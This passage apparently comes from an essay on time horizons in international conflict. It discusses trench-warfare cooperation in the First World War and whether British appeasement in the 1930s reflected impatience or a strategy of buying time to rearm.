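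According to Axelrod, soldiers in the same war began to cooperate with the enemy when their units faced each other across the trenches for long periods. They could expect to meet the same enemy the next day, and neither unit could end the contest by attacking. Their governments had more reason to hope for a decisive victory. This contrast fits the view that the effect of a long shadow of the future depends on whether one side can eliminate the other, although the soldiers were also risking their own lives, which may explain part of the difference.

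### Appeasement in the 1930s

Britain and France faced a growing German threat in the 1930s but did not fight a preventive war. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy noted in 2007 that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons, which reduces their incentive to take military action against future threats. On this view, British and French leaders chose appeasement because they were unwilling to fight a war now to prevent a worse one later, and longer time horizons would have made them less willing to compromise.

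But a patient government may also put off a war if it expects to become stronger. Ripsman and Levy argued that British leaders were buying time to rearm. A government may make concessions because it is impatient or because it plans to fight later on better terms, so we can't tell from the concessions alone which one caused them.

Spending on arms is better evidence of how much a government valued the future. Rearmament is a sacrifice now for security later, so a government that made concessions because it cared little about the future would also avoid military spending, whereas one that was buying time would spend heavily. Britain increased its military spending sharply in the later 1930s, which counts against extreme impatience but does not show that the government made its concessions to buy time. Cabinet papers that compared the expected balance of forces in different years would be more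 informative. If ministers expected Germany's lead to grow and still preferred to wait, a short horizon becomes more likely, whereas if they expected Britain to catch up, waiting made sense even at a high δ.
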